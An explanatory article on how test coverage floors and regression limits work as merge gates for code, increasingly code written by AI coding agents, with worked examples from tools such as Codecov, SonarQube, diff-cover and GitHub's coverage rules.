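# Test coverage thresholds and regression limits as safety controls for machine-generated code

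## Tests, coverage and the checks a code change must pass

Test coverage is the share of a program's code that runs when its automated tests run. Software teams use it to judge how thorough their testing is. Many also block a proposed change if tests run too little of the new code, or if the change lowers the whole program's coverage by too much. Both rules now apply to a large amount of code that AI systems write, often along with the tests.

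Joan Miller and Clifford Maloney published the first account of test coverage in 1963, in *Communications of the ACM*. Coverage is now a factor in the US guidelines for certifying avionics and in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires tests to run every statement and take every decision each way for software at two of its four levels of criticality. Most software is not subject to any such standard, so any coverage requirement is one the team has chosen to set in its own tools.

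### What a test does

A test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a given input and checks the result. The part that checks the result is called the test oracle. In most tests the oracle is an assertion, a line that gives an expected value and makes the test fail if the program returns anything else. Whoever writes the test should ideally take that value from the requirement, which describes what the program is supposed to do. Some tests have no oracle and pass as long as the program finishes without an error. A test suite is the whole set of tests for a codebase. Teams rerun it at every change because fixing one thing can easily break another.

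Suppose a shop's requirement is that refunds are due up to and including day 30 after a purchase. A programmer writes this function in the language Python, where `days` is the number of days since the purchase:

```
1  def refund_due(days):
2      due = False
3      if days < 30:
4          due = True
5      return due
```

The function sets its answer to "no refund", changes it to "refund" if fewer than 30 days have passed, and returns it. Its test suite has two tests, one that uses day 10 and expects a refund and one that uses day 40 and expects none. Both pass.

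### How a tool measures coverage

Coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, works in three phases. In the first, it monitors the program while the tests run. The Python interpreter can call a function supplied by the tool each time it executes a line, and that function records the file and line number. These calls slow the program down. In Python 3.12 and later, the tool can reduce the slowdown by turning off the calls for a line once that line has run. This doesn't affect simple coverage, which records only whether a line ran, not how many times.

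In the second phase the tool works out which lines could have run. A compiled Python file contains a table of line numbers, and the tool takes the executable lines from that table, leaving out such things as the explanatory text that programmers put at the top of a function. Subtracting the lines that did run from the lines that could have run leaves the ones that no test reached. The third phase turns these lists into a report, which usually leads with a percentage:

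line coverage = (executable lines that at least one test runs ÷ all executable lines) × 100%

A second percentage concerns decisions. An "if" has two possible outcomes, true and false, and a suite may exercise only one of them. To find out, the tool records pairs of line numbers, each pair showing that execution moved from one line to the next. In the refund function, the test for day 10 moves from line 3 to line 4, because 10 is less than 30. The test for day 40 skips line 4 and moves from line 3 straight to line 5. Those two pairs are the two outcomes of the decision on line 3. The tool gets the full list of possible outcomes by analysing the structure of the source code, and the formula has the same shape as before:

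branch coverage = (decision outcomes that at least one test takes ÷ all decision outcomes) × 100%

The function has five executable lines (Python executes line 1 when it loads the file) and one decision with two outcomes. The figures for the possible test suites are below.

| Tests in the suite | Lines run | Line coverage | Outcomes taken | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 of 5 = 100% | true | 1 of 2 = 50% |
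| Day 40 only | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 of 5 = 80% | false | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| Day 10 and day 40 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 of 5 = 100% | true, false | 2 of 2 = 100% |

The day-10 test alone gives 100% line coverage, even though no test checks what happens when a customer comes back too late. Branch coverage reveals that gap, which is the main reason to measure it. With both tests, line and branch coverage are both 100%, and every test passes.

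The code is still wrong, and the tests don't reveal the error because neither uses day 30. The customer is due a refund on that day under the requirement, but the function returns `False` because 30 is not less than 30. Line 3 should read `days <= 30`.

Avionics software often has to meet a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which applies where a decision combines several conditions, as in "if the item is unopened and the customer has a receipt". Tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Path coverage, another stricter measure, requires tests to follow every possible route through the code. It soon becomes impractical, because ten "if" statements in a row have 20 outcomes between them but up to 1,024 routes. Everyday thresholds are much simpler. For instance, the one in GitHub's *Setting code quality thresholds for pull requests* is a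 minimum percentage of lines covered.

### From pull request to merge gate

Programmers keep a codebase in a repository, which stores the files and the history of changes to them. One version, the default branch, is the common starting point for further work. To change it, an author edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for checks and review before it is merged into the default branch. Much of this happens on GitHub, the world's largest code host, which Microsoft owns.

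New code in a pull request triggers continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change before it is merged into the project. According to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, a run can include automated tests, checks on whether the change affects existing features, and scans for security vulnerabilities. The same run produces the coverage data, because the coverage tool only has to monitor the test suite as it executes. The team's pipeline can then upload the tool's report to the hosting platform. With the feature announced in GitHub's *Code coverage on pull requests is now in public preview*, reviewers see the total coverage percentage on the pull request page.

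At that point, a reviewer may ignore the percentage. A merge gate, which is an automated check that a pull request must pass before anyone can merge it, makes the percentage binding.

How strictly a gate blocks changes depends on settings that are easy to overlook. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check lets a change through if its status is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral", so a check that never ran can satisfy the requirement. Repository administrators are exempt by default, though a team can extend the rules to them. Another setting, on by default for required checks, requires the author to update the pull request with the latest changes from its target branch before merging. Without it, two changes that passed separately can break the program once both are merged.

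One of the two kinds of merge gate that use coverage blocks a pull request when tests run too small a share of the lines the change adds or modifies. This share is called diff coverage. Qlty, a code-quality service, offers this check and lets the team set the minimum.

A regression limit blocks a pull request that would lower the whole codebase's coverage by more than a set number of percentage points. GitHub calls this setting "maximum coverage drop" in *Restricting code coverage on pull requests* and measures the drop against the default branch.

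Independent services had offered such checks for years before GitHub built them into its merge rules. At the end of June, GitHub (2026) gave teams a preview of a rule that can block merging based on a minimum coverage percentage, a maximum drop in coverage, or both. The minimum applies to the whole codebase, not to the changed code alone. Teams can first run the rule in a trial mode that shows which pull requests it would have blocked.

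### Code and tests from the same system

When the rule left preview in July, GitHub (2026) presented the wider product as a way for teams to trust what they ship now that AI has sped up the output of code. GitHub sells the product, so it has an interest in that account. The growth in output is real, though, and most of it involves coding agents.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a codebase, runs commands and submits changes with little human help. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop around a large language model, the kind of AI system that also powers chatbots. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running the tests, and software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model marks the task as complete. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor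 and Devin. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines as a person typed, whereas an agent can turn an instruction into a finished pull request.

Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, as Tom's Hardware reported in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. The number of merged pull requests had roughly quadrupled in a year. Unless the number of reviewers has grown at the same rate, each change now gets less human attention, and the decision to merge it depends more on automated checks.

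Some companies report higher shares for their own code. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its AI model Claude made more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that the filing never defines a "contribution" and leaves open how much of the code reached users without human editing. At Google, according to Pichai (2026) in *Cloud Next ‘26*, AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code*, warns against ranking companies by such numbers, since some count new code, some shipped code and some any work that AI assisted. GitHub's figure covers far more projects and is probably the better guide to the general trend, but it may include pull requests that an agent started and a person then largely rewrote.

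Coding agents write tests as well as code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents, most in Python and the rest in Java. Of the pull requests that changed code, 49.6% also changed tests. Moran considers this a shortfall, and it is one for a team that wants tests with every change. It also means that in about half of these pull requests, the same agent produced both the code and at least some of the tests.

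The tests already in a repository often don't run the new code. In Moran's sample, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none of the changed lines. When existing tests run none of the changed lines, the change can meet a minimum coverage threshold for changed code only if someone, most likely the agent, adds tests.

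Milanese and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger sample, comparing 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that showed none, all from 391 Java repositories. Across all repositories, the two groups changed test code about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). But projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents, so the pooled figures can hide differences within projects. Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. Those pull requests also added new tests more often, and modified or deleted existing tests less often. The traces don't show who wrote which line, so a person may have written the tests in a pull request where the agent wrote the code, or the reverse.

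Even so, cases where one system writes both the code and its tests are common enough to plan for. A coding agent could submit the refund function and its two tests in a single pull request. Every test would pass, and with 100% coverage the change would meet any coverage threshold, but the function would still handle day 30 incorrectly.

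## Coverage floors on changed code

A coverage floor is the lowest coverage that a merge gate accepts. Many teams apply it to diff coverage:

diff coverage = covered changed lines ÷ (covered changed lines + missed changed lines) × 100%

A pull request that adds no tests still passes the coverage floor if existing tests run the lines it changes.

Teams measure changed code separately because one pull request barely moves the overall coverage of a large codebase. edX, an online-course provider, built the tool diff-cover for this purpose. In Open edX's *Diff-cover* (2013), edX test engineer Will Daly explained that a project with 72% coverage could still have 72% after a developer changes a few dozen lines. A reviewer looking at that number can't tell whether the new lines have tests.

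### From the diff to a percentage

The calculation starts with a diff, a list of the lines that differ between two versions of the code. The diff normally compares the pull request with the merge base, the point on the default branch where the author's copy split off, because comparing with the newest default branch could include other people's work. The calculation ignores deleted lines, since no test can run them.

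Next, the tool removes changes that tests aren't supposed to cover. These are mainly test files, but also comments, blank lines and other non-executable lines. The gate described in *Code Coverage in Gerrit*, a guide for developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, recognises most test files by file name or folder.

The tool then looks up each remaining line in the coverage report by file and line number. This step causes most of the surprises:

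- If the file paths in the report start from a different folder, nothing matches. diff-cover (2026) then prints "No lines with coverage information in this diff", which is also what an author would expect to see after editing only the documentation.
- A coverage report may list a statement that spans several lines only under its first line. diff-cover can therefore overlook an edit further down, unless the user turns on an option that copies the first line's result to the rest.
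- A new file that no test loads may be missing from the report altogether. According to CodeScene's *Check Code Coverage in Pull Requests and Merge Requests*, that company's gate counts the file as uncovered and estimates how many executable lines it has. covgate, a command-line tool for enforcing floors on changed code, skips the file, at least in the release candidate of version 0.2.0. The same untested file can fail one gate and pass the other.

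Finally, the tool adds up the lines over all files and divides. Suppose a pull request changes four files:

| File | Changed lines | Executable lines counted | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refunds.py` | 40 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| `emails.py` | 14 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| `test_refunds.py` | 60 | 0 (test file) | 0 | 0 |
| `README.md` | 8 | 0 (documentation) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

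Diff coverage is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%, so the pull request fails a floor of 80%. It would pass if tests ran two more of the missed lines. Because the tool adds up lines across files instead of averaging the files' percentages, a large well-tested file can make up for a small untested one.

A coverage floor blocks a merge only if the merge gate checks the result. diff-cover exits with an error code when the score is too low, which a pipeline can treat as a failed step. On Microsoft's Azure DevOps platform, CodeScene's command can print that the gate failed and still exit successfully, because CodeScene reports the result through a separate status. If a team there requires only a successful build, code below the floor can still be merged.

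### Changed-file coverage

Changed-file coverage counts every line, old and new, in the files that a pull request touches. It's easy to confuse with diff coverage, and some tools show both. The *Coverage* plug-in for Jenkins, a widely used automation server, lets a team set separate gates for the whole project, the modified files and the modified lines. In its sample output, the three line-coverage figures for one build are 88.44%, 87.96% and 91.81%. The figures need not be this close. The table below gives two cases with a floor of 80%, assuming that every line is executable.

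| Change | Changed-file coverage | Diff coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A 900-line file at 90% gains 100 untested lines | 810 ÷ 1,000 = 81%, passes | 0 ÷ 100 = 0%, fails |
| A 500-line file at 20% gains 10 tested lines | 110 ÷ 510 = 21.6%, fails | 10 ÷ 10 = 100%, passes |

In both cases the old lines largely decide the changed-file score because they outnumber the new ones. An author could add 112 untested lines to the first file before its score fell below 80%. The author of the second change would need tests for another 298 old lines before merging ten well-tested new ones. Changed-file coverage is still useful to a reviewer because it falls when a change stops tests from reaching old code in the same file. As a floor, however, it mostly rewards or punishes authors for how well the file was tested before their change.

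### How tools set the floor

Codecov, an independent coverage service, calls its check on changed lines the patch status. Codecov's *Status Checks* illustrates it with a pull request that adds two lines to a function named `divide`. The first line checks whether the divisor is zero or less, and the second raises an error if it is. With no tests, patch coverage is 0%. A test that divides 10 by 1 runs the first line and raises coverage to 50%, and a test that divides 1 by 0 brings it to 100%. The example function multiplies its inputs instead of dividing them, presumably by mistake. Neither test reveals this, because 10 × 1 and 10 ÷ 1 are both 10, and patch coverage doesn't count the faulty line because it is outside the diff.

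A team can set a fixed coverage target in Codecov, such as 75%, or keep the default automatic target, which is the coverage of the commit that Codecov compares the change against. With the automatic target, new code has to be about as well tested as the existing code. Another setting lets coverage fall short of the target by a chosen amount.

The automatic target is lenient for projects that have few tests. At 43% overall coverage, more than half of the new lines can go untested. The target is strict in a well-tested project. On a pull request to pytest, a testing framework for Python, Codecov (2024) reported a failure with 60.00% of the diff covered against a target of 96.54%. With that target and no allowance, one missed line fails any change with fewer than 29 executable lines.

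SonarQube, Sonar's code-analysis product, combines coverage with other conditions in a "quality gate". According to Sonar's *Understanding quality gates*, the gate applies only its new-code conditions to pull requests, where new code is code that differs from the target branch. The default gate requires at least 80% coverage of new code.

Sonar also recommends a gate for projects in which agents write or modify code. The coverage requirement in its *Quality gate for agentic AI* is again 80%, as it was in the gate for AI code that this one replaced. The new gate adds a condition on risks in third-party packages, because an agent may install them without anyone vetting them. That condition needs a separate subscription, and SonarQube skips it for customers without one.

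An 80% floor in SonarQube isn't quite an 80% floor on lines. Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics* defines coverage as a mix of lines and conditions:

SonarQube coverage = (conditions that were true at least once + covered lines) ÷ (all conditions + all executable lines)

The monitoring company Datadog counts a line with several possible outcomes towards patch coverage only once tests have covered all of them, according to its *Code Coverage Calculation*. If the coverage report contains no branch data, Datadog counts the line as soon as a test runs it.

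These differences can decide whether a change passes. Suppose a pull request adds the five-line refund function from the previous section and includes only the day-40 test, which never makes the "if" condition true.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 4 of 5 lines | 80% |
| SonarQube coverage | (0 + 4) ÷ (1 + 5) | 67% |
| Datadog patch coverage | 3 of 5 lines fully covered | 60% |
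| Branch coverage | 1 of 2 outcomes | 50% |

Only the first score meets a floor of 80%. A team that switches tools but keeps the 80% floor may unintentionally change what the floor requires.

covgate keeps the measures apart and lets a team set a floor for each. It can also apply different floors to different parts of a codebase. In its example for a web application, the program logic needs 90% of changed lines and 80% of changed branches, while the components that draw the screen need 80% and 60%. Any other changed file needs 80% of its changed lines. The argument for the lower figures is that tests written to reach the last few branches of a screen component tend to be brittle and make later redesigns slower. That seems reasonable, although it also means that whoever writes the path rules decides which code can go with less testing. In the release candidate, covgate stops with an error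 if a changed file matches two of the specific rules, or if it contains measurable code and no rule applies to it.

covgate is partly meant for coding agents. Agents that run in the cloud often work on an incomplete copy of the repository that lacks the default branch, and then an ordinary diff tool has nothing to compare the change with. covgate can save the starting point when a task begins, so that the agent can check its own diff coverage before it submits anything.

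### Small, empty and moved changes

Percentage floors work badly on small changes. A one-line change scores either 0% or 100%. Under an 80% floor, a change with four executable lines or fewer must have all of them covered, since three out of four is only 75%, while a five-line change can leave one uncovered.

SonarQube deals with this by exempting small changes. By default, its gate ignores the coverage condition until there are at least 20 new lines. Sonar's current documentation for SonarQube Server, which customers run themselves, describes these as lines to cover, meaning executable lines. For SonarQube Cloud, which Sonar hosts, Sonar still describes the limit as 20 new lines of any kind.

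The difference matters for changes that consist mostly of comments or other non-executable text. In *How many min new lines are required for the Quality Gate check*, Aravind described a pull request that failed with 0% coverage although only one of its 144 new lines needed coverage. The older version of SonarQube Server counted all 144 towards the 20-line threshold. The current Server rule would exempt that change.

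Campbell (2025) told users on Sonar's forum that the company had met the problem in its own testing, where trying to reach 80% coverage on about five lines brought diminishing returns. But small changes can still be unsafe. The error in the refund function is a single missing character, and with the exemption on, a pull request that changed only that line could merge without any test running it.

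Changes small enough to be exempt from the coverage condition can also add up. Campbell was answering a user whose branch passed with 80.3% coverage, but whose main branch failed with 79.9% after the merge. Campbell suspected that the main branch already had fewer than 20 new lines, poorly covered, and that the condition began to apply when the merge took it over the limit. An author could likewise split 100 untested lines into six pull requests, and the condition would apply to none of them. The main branch's gate might well fail later, but the code would already be merged. Project administrators can turn the exemption off.

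Some teams stop enforcing a coverage floor on changed code. *chore*, a pull request on GitHub, switched Codecov's patch status to informational mode, in which Codecov still reports the coverage percentage but always passes the change. The pull request gave the example of a one-line typo fix on a web page, which would score 0% and leave overall coverage unchanged. The switch kept such fixes from failing but also removed the floor for every other change. Some Chromium teams keep the floor but allow exceptions. They block changes with diff coverage below a preset level, 70% by default, unless the author adds a reason from a fixed list to the change description. The list includes trivial changes, code that is hard to test and large-scale restructuring. Reviewers can then see who bypassed the floor and why.

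Coverage is 0 ÷ 0 for a diff with no executable lines, so each tool needs a convention for scoring it. covgate scores it as 100%, which is sensible for a documentation change. But if an agent mistakenly saves covgate's starting point after committing its work instead of before, the diff is empty and the check passes.

Old code can also appear as new in a diff. In *Why is patch 0.00% with a red X?*, toymachiner62 described getting 0% from Codecov after only renaming some variables. A reply on Codecov's forum explained that the software treats a modified line as one line removed and another added. No test ran those lines before or after the change. Moving files can have the same effect on a larger scale. In *Moved files should not be new code*, KantarBruceAdams reported that SonarQube seemed to treat an entire codebase as new after a pull request moved its source files to another folder. Sonar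 had called this a known limitation in an earlier reply, quoted in *Changed line count not taking into account moved files*, and had no plans at that time to fix it.

diff-cover can ignore changes in whitespace, which helps when an author only re-indents code, but that option does nothing for renamed variables. There is something to be said for failing a rename in untested code, since a slip in one place can break the program and no test would notice. It's harder to defend when an automatic tool has reformatted a thousand old lines and the author has to write tests for all of them or find a way round the gate.

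### A legacy library and the case for the floor

A SonarQube user described a problem with the rule in *When Quality Gates Punish Real Coverage Gains*. The codebase was a shared library dating from 2012 or earlier, with 43% overall coverage. The user planned to have AI generate tests for it while fixing some of the problems that SonarQube had flagged. The resulting pull request changed 129 lines, and tests covered 70% of them, below the 80% floor. More work raised coverage to 75%. Some of the remaining code was very hard to test without restructuring it, which the user considered risky in an old, widely used library that lacked tests.

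The user eventually reverted one of the improved files, which restored its flagged problems. With fewer changed lines in the diff, the score rose above 80% and the pull request passed. If the percentages refer to lines alone, about 97 of the 129 changed lines had been covered before the revert. Testing seven more would have met the threshold, but so would removing as few as eight uncovered lines from the diff, because 97 ÷ 121 is just over 80%.

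The new tests had extended coverage by 650 lines across the library, but the floor counted almost none of them. The user suggested dividing all newly covered lines, old and new, by the number of changed lines, which would have given 504%. That formula would be a poor replacement for the floor as a gate, because several hundred newly covered old lines could offset 129 new lines that no test runs. Nobody has yet seen how those new lines behave in use.

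This is one person's account, and it can be read as support for the floor. The floor blocked an untested edit to code that many other programs depend on, and leaving that file alone may well have been safer. But the floor applies equally to adding untested code and to tidying code that was already untested, and in this case it discouraged the tidying. A documented exception would probably have been better for the library. CodeScene advises teams that accept uncovered code to explain the decision in a comment on the pull request.

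The general case for the floor is that a team can adopt it at any level of existing coverage, without first writing tests for years of old code. When a change fails, the author gets a short list of lines they have just written and still remember. A minimum for the whole codebase has neither advantage. covgate's documentation gives the example of a 10,000-line codebase with 85% coverage and a minimum of 80%. A developer can add 200 untested lines and the change still passes, because overall coverage falls only to 83.3%.

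edX offers the best-known success. Its coverage rose from under 50% to 87% in ten months, and Open edX credited diff-cover with part of the rise. The developers were also working hard on testing in general during those months, and the account comes from the tool's original author, so it's unclear how much the tool contributed. The mechanism is plausible, at least: if new code is better tested than old code, the overall figure goes up as the codebase grows.

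A floor on changed code can also lower overall coverage if the codebase starts above the floor. With an 80% floor, adding 200 lines at exactly 80% to a codebase of 10,000 lines at 85% brings the total down to 84.9%, and if every later change also just meets the floor, overall coverage drifts towards 80%. covgate's documentation says overall coverage will stay level or rise with an 80% floor on changed code, which can't be right for a codebase that starts above 80%.

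### Effects outside the changed lines

A change can alter the behavior of code outside the diff. Suppose the shop keeps its refund period in a settings file, and a pull request changes it from 30 days to 3. The changed line runs whenever a test loads the file, so diff coverage is 100%. Every function that uses the setting now behaves differently, but a test fails only if it checks the behavior that changed. Daly gave the same warning in 2013 about systems with closely interdependent parts, and recommended integration tests, which run several components together.

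Codecov has a separate status for lines outside the diff whose coverage has changed, and Jenkins shows such changes when altered tests cause them. Both can show that tests no longer run some old code. Neither can detect the problem with the refund setting, because the tests run the same lines as before and only the results differ.

In the extreme case, a pull request only deletes a test. Diff coverage then has no changed lines to count, but any code that only that test ran is now untested. Detecting this requires measuring coverage across the whole codebase, as a regression limit does.

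## Limits on how far overall coverage may fall

To apply a regression limit, the pipeline runs the whole test suite on the pull request and compares overall coverage with an earlier figure, the baseline.

Teams set the limit in percentage points, so a fall from 85% to 84% is one point, but tools often print the drop with a percent sign. In an example from *maximum_coverage_drop.feature*, a specification for the Ruby coverage tool SimpleCov, coverage falls from 88.09% to 84.78% and the tool reports a drop of "3.31%". That is 3.31 points, or 3.8% of the original figure.

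### How much untested code a limit admits

Suppose a codebase has N executable lines and overall coverage C, and a pull request adds n lines with coverage p. The number of covered lines rises from CN to CN + pn, and the total rises from N to N + n. The new overall coverage is therefore (CN + pn) ÷ (N + n). Subtracting this from C gives the fall:

fall = n(C − p) ÷ (N + n)

If the new lines are better covered than the old ones, the result is negative and overall coverage rises. If no test runs the new lines, p is zero and the fall is nC ÷ (N + n). Setting that equal to the limit t and solving for n gives the largest number of wholly untested lines that one pull request can add:

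n = tN ÷ (C − t)

If a codebase of 10,000 lines has 85% coverage, and coverage may fall by at most 0.5 percentage points, the codebase can gain up to 59 untested lines (0.5 × 10,000 ÷ 84.5 ≈ 59.2). This allowance grows in proportion to the size of the codebase.

| Size of codebase (85% covered) | Limit of 0.1 points | Limit of 0.5 points | Limit of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 1 | 5 | 11 |
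| 10,000 lines | 11 | 59 | 119 |
| 100,000 lines | 117 | 591 | 1,190 |
| 1,000,000 lines | 1,177 | 5,917 | 11,904 |

In a small project, a limit of 0.5 percentage points is about as strict as a coverage floor on the new code, but in a project of a million lines it would let through an entire new component with no tests. GitHub lets an organization apply one coverage rule to many repositories and describes this as a way to hold them to the same standard. A limit in percentage points, however, would be much stricter for small repositories than for large ones.

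The limit is also looser for a poorly tested codebase, because each added untested line lowers its coverage percentage by less. At 43% coverage, the level of the legacy library described earlier, a 10,000-line codebase can gain 117 untested lines instead of 59 without exceeding the limit.

The limit allows even larger additions when they are partly tested. If tests cover 60% of the new lines, the codebase of 10,000 lines at 85% coverage can take 204 of them under the 0.5-point limit. If tests cover at least 84.5% of the new lines, the limit allows an addition of any size, because the fall in overall coverage is always smaller than C − p, which is then at most 0.5 points.

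A drop limit can still let new "coverage debt" accumulate, although GitHub tells engineering leads that blocking pull requests with such thresholds prevents it. The number of uncovered lines a drop limit allows grows with the codebase, so a fixed limit on that number would work better in a large one. covgate offers a fixed limit for changed lines, alongside its percentage floors.

### Three baselines

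GitHub's rule compares a pull request's coverage with the default branch's. According to GitHub's *Code coverage reference*, the service stores the latest coverage upload for each branch, so the default branch's figure changes as people merge. If a pull request lowers coverage by 0.4 points and passes, the lower figure becomes the baseline for the next one.

A limit on each merge still allows coverage to drift down. With a limit of 0.5 points, twenty merges that each lose 0.5 take a codebase from 85% to 75%. In a codebase of 10,000 lines, adding 1,333 untested lines causes this drop, an average of 67 per pull request. The gate would block a single pull request that added all 1,333, but it doesn't count losses from earlier merges. Coverage can drift this way without anyone trying to evade the rule. A team that merges many changes a day, each a little less well tested than the old code, could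 lose ten points within weeks.

Using the latest figure can also penalize an author for someone else's work. GitHub's sample workflow measures the latest version of the pull request without first merging it into the default branch. Suppose a colleague merges new tests that raise the default branch's coverage from 85% to 86%. An open pull request that lacks those tests still measures 85%, which looks like a one-point drop even if it only corrects a comment. Updating the pull request from the default branch fixes the problem. If coverage on the default branch has fallen instead, an outdated pull request can lower coverage by more than the limit and still pass.

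A fixed minimum stops the drift at a known level. With a minimum of 80%, coverage can't go from 85% to 75%, however many steps it takes. But the minimum doesn't prevent a large drop above that level. A codebase of 10,000 lines at 85% could take 625 untested lines in one pull request and still be at 80%. GitHub's rule lets a team combine a maximum drop, which limits the fall from each pull request, with a minimum, which limits the total fall. With a maximum drop of 0.5 points and a minimum of 80%, a codebase at 85% could lose the full 0.5 points in each of ten merges before the minimum blocked any further fall.

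A minimum blocks every change to a codebase that is already below it, including pull requests that add tests but not enough to reach the minimum. For the library at 43%, a minimum of 80% would be useless as a merge gate. The team would have to set the minimum at 43% or lower and raise it by hand as coverage improved.

A ratchet automatically uses the highest coverage so far as the baseline, so the baseline can rise but never fall. Small losses add up because the gate compares each new figure with the same peak. If the limit is 0.5 percentage points, coverage can never settle more than 0.5 points below its peak, whereas it could lose that much at every merge if the baseline were the latest default branch.

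SimpleCov saves a run's coverage figure in a file and compares the next run with it, but it doesn't update the figure after every run. In the example with the 3.31-point fall, the limit is 3.14 points, so the run fails and the saved figure stays at 88.09%. Without a limit, the run passes and SimpleCov saves 84.78%. It presumably also saves the lower figure after a fall within the limit, since that run passes too, and coverage can then drift down as it can under GitHub's rule. According to SimpleCov's release notes, the check passes if there is no earlier figure for the chosen measure.

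A maximum drop of 0 makes SimpleCov reject any fall in coverage, but in GitHub's rule it turns the limit off. A team that moved from SimpleCov to GitHub and kept the 0 would lose its limit without any error message. To forbid nearly every fall on GitHub, the team would have to enter the smallest positive number that the field accepts.

### Bernstein's ratchet

*Coverage ratchet* describes a working example from Bernstein, a software project whose tests covered 77.51% of its lines in May 2026. A file in the project's repository records that total and a floor of 85% for diff coverage. The floor was 80% before the ratchet, and the maintainers raised it to hold new code to a slightly higher standard.

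After each merge to the main branch, a script compares the latest measured total with the saved baseline. If the total has risen, the script opens a pull request to update the baseline, so a person can review every change to it. If the total has fallen by more than 0.05 points, the script reports a drop. Otherwise, the baseline stays the same, so small losses can't add up as they would if each one reset it. With a baseline of 77.51%, coverage can fall to 77.46% without a warning, but no lower.

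The same script can raise the diff floor by one point a week until it reaches 90%, again through a pull request that someone has to approve. The weekly schedule is off by default.

For now the ratchet only gives warnings. The diff coverage check reports a shortfall but always passes, and the total coverage check runs after the merge, too late to block anything. The maintainers could make the diff floor binding by removing one setting. Making the total binding would take more work, and the maintainers advise against just adding its check to the required ones, because a check that runs only after merging would leave every pull request waiting for a result. The ratchet preserves the record of past coverage, but someone still has to act on its warnings to keep coverage from falling.

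The rollout is cautious because cancelled test runs produce incomplete coverage reports, which make the total look lower than it is. Bernstein merges changes so quickly that a new run often cancels the previous one before its tests finish. If the limit were binding, these false drops would delay good changes or push people into lowering the baseline. The documentation tells maintainers not to lower the baseline because of a cancelled run and to wait for the next complete one.

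### Codecov's tolerance

Codecov's check on overall coverage, called the project status, has a target and a tolerance (the "threshold"). How the tolerance works depends on the target.

With the automatic target, a tolerance of 1% limits regression to one percentage point. With a fixed target such as 80%, the tolerance applies to the 80%. Codecov's *Common Configurations* describes the tolerance as "the leniency in hitting the target". With a 1% tolerance, any coverage of 79% or more passes, no matter how high it was before.

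keefertaylor, in *Threshold not working*, ran into this on Codecov's forum. The project had 82.19% coverage, a target of 80% and a tolerance of 1%. A pull request took coverage down to 80.88%, a fall of 1.31 points, and passed. keefertaylor had expected a failure. Codecov moved the question to private support without explaining the result in the thread, but the documented rule accounts for it: 80.88% is above the target, so the tolerance never comes into play. With the automatic target, the same pull request would have failed.

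The name "threshold" suggests a limit in its own right, so the setting is easy to misunderstand. Ariya Hidayat seems to have misunderstood it when configuring Codecov for Metabase, a data-analysis program. In *codecov.yml*, Hidayat set a target of 78% for the back end, with a note that coverage must always be at least that high, and a threshold of 5% so that people could delete well-tested code. Under Codecov's rule, the two settings together accept any coverage down to 73%, no matter how far it falls in one step. Hidayat also turned off the check on changed lines because he considered Codecov's calculation incorrect, so nothing else in the file would have blocked an untested addition.

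A team using Codecov can require at least 80% coverage and block any drop of more than one percentage point by defining two project statuses and requiring both. One status has a fixed target of 80% and no tolerance, and the other has the automatic target and a tolerance of 1%. Codecov has no single setting that enforces both limits, and it doesn't offer project checks for private repositories on its "team" plan.

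### Falls caused by deleting code

Overall coverage can fall even when nobody adds an untested line. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 lines, 85% of them covered, and a team deletes an old feature whose 1,000 lines are all covered. That leaves 7,500 covered lines out of 9,000, or 83.3%. A drop limit of 0.5 percentage points would block the change, though the remaining lines are as well tested as before.

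In the previous section, adding 200 untested lines to such a codebase also brought coverage down to 83.3%. The overall figure therefore doesn't show whether a change removed dead code or added code that no test has run.

The general formula for deleting d lines with coverage q is:

fall = d(q − C) ÷ (N − d)

Coverage falls whenever the deleted code was better tested than average. With the 0.5-point limit, the team could delete at most 322 fully covered lines at a time. Shortening well-tested code can also lower coverage. If an author rewrites a 1,000-line module in 400 lines, and both versions are fully covered, overall coverage drops to 84.0% and the gate blocks the improvement. Deleting 1,000 untested lines, by contrast, would raise coverage to 94.4%.

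By default, Codecov recalculates the baseline as if the deleted lines had never existed, according to its *Removed Code Behavior*. In Codecov's example, tests cover nine of a project's ten lines, and a pull request removes three covered lines and adds one covered line. Coverage falls from 90% to 87.5%. But without the three removed lines, the baseline is six out of seven, or 85.7%, so the change counts as a rise and passes. For the deleted feature, the same method sets the baseline at 83.3%, which eliminates the fall.

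Untested additions still count under this method. If the author deleted the feature and also added 100 untested lines, coverage would be 82.4% against an adjusted baseline of 83.3%, and the 0.5-point limit would block the change. The adjustment works only with the automatic target, so a project just above a fixed minimum can still fail after a harmless deletion.

Other tools leave the problem to the team. The code-quality service Codacy recommends in *Adjusting quality gates* that teams allow a drop of at least 0.10 points so that the gate doesn't block some kinds of restructuring. A 0.10-point allowance helps with small edits, but in the example codebase it would cover the deletion of only 66 fully tested lines. Bernstein's documentation suggests adding a test or lowering the saved total in the same pull request, with a one-line justification. Lowering the total gives up the strict rule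 that the baseline never falls, but it leaves a visible record of who lowered it and why. That seems better than a tolerance large enough for any deletion, because such a tolerance would also apply to every other change.

### Coverage that changes between runs

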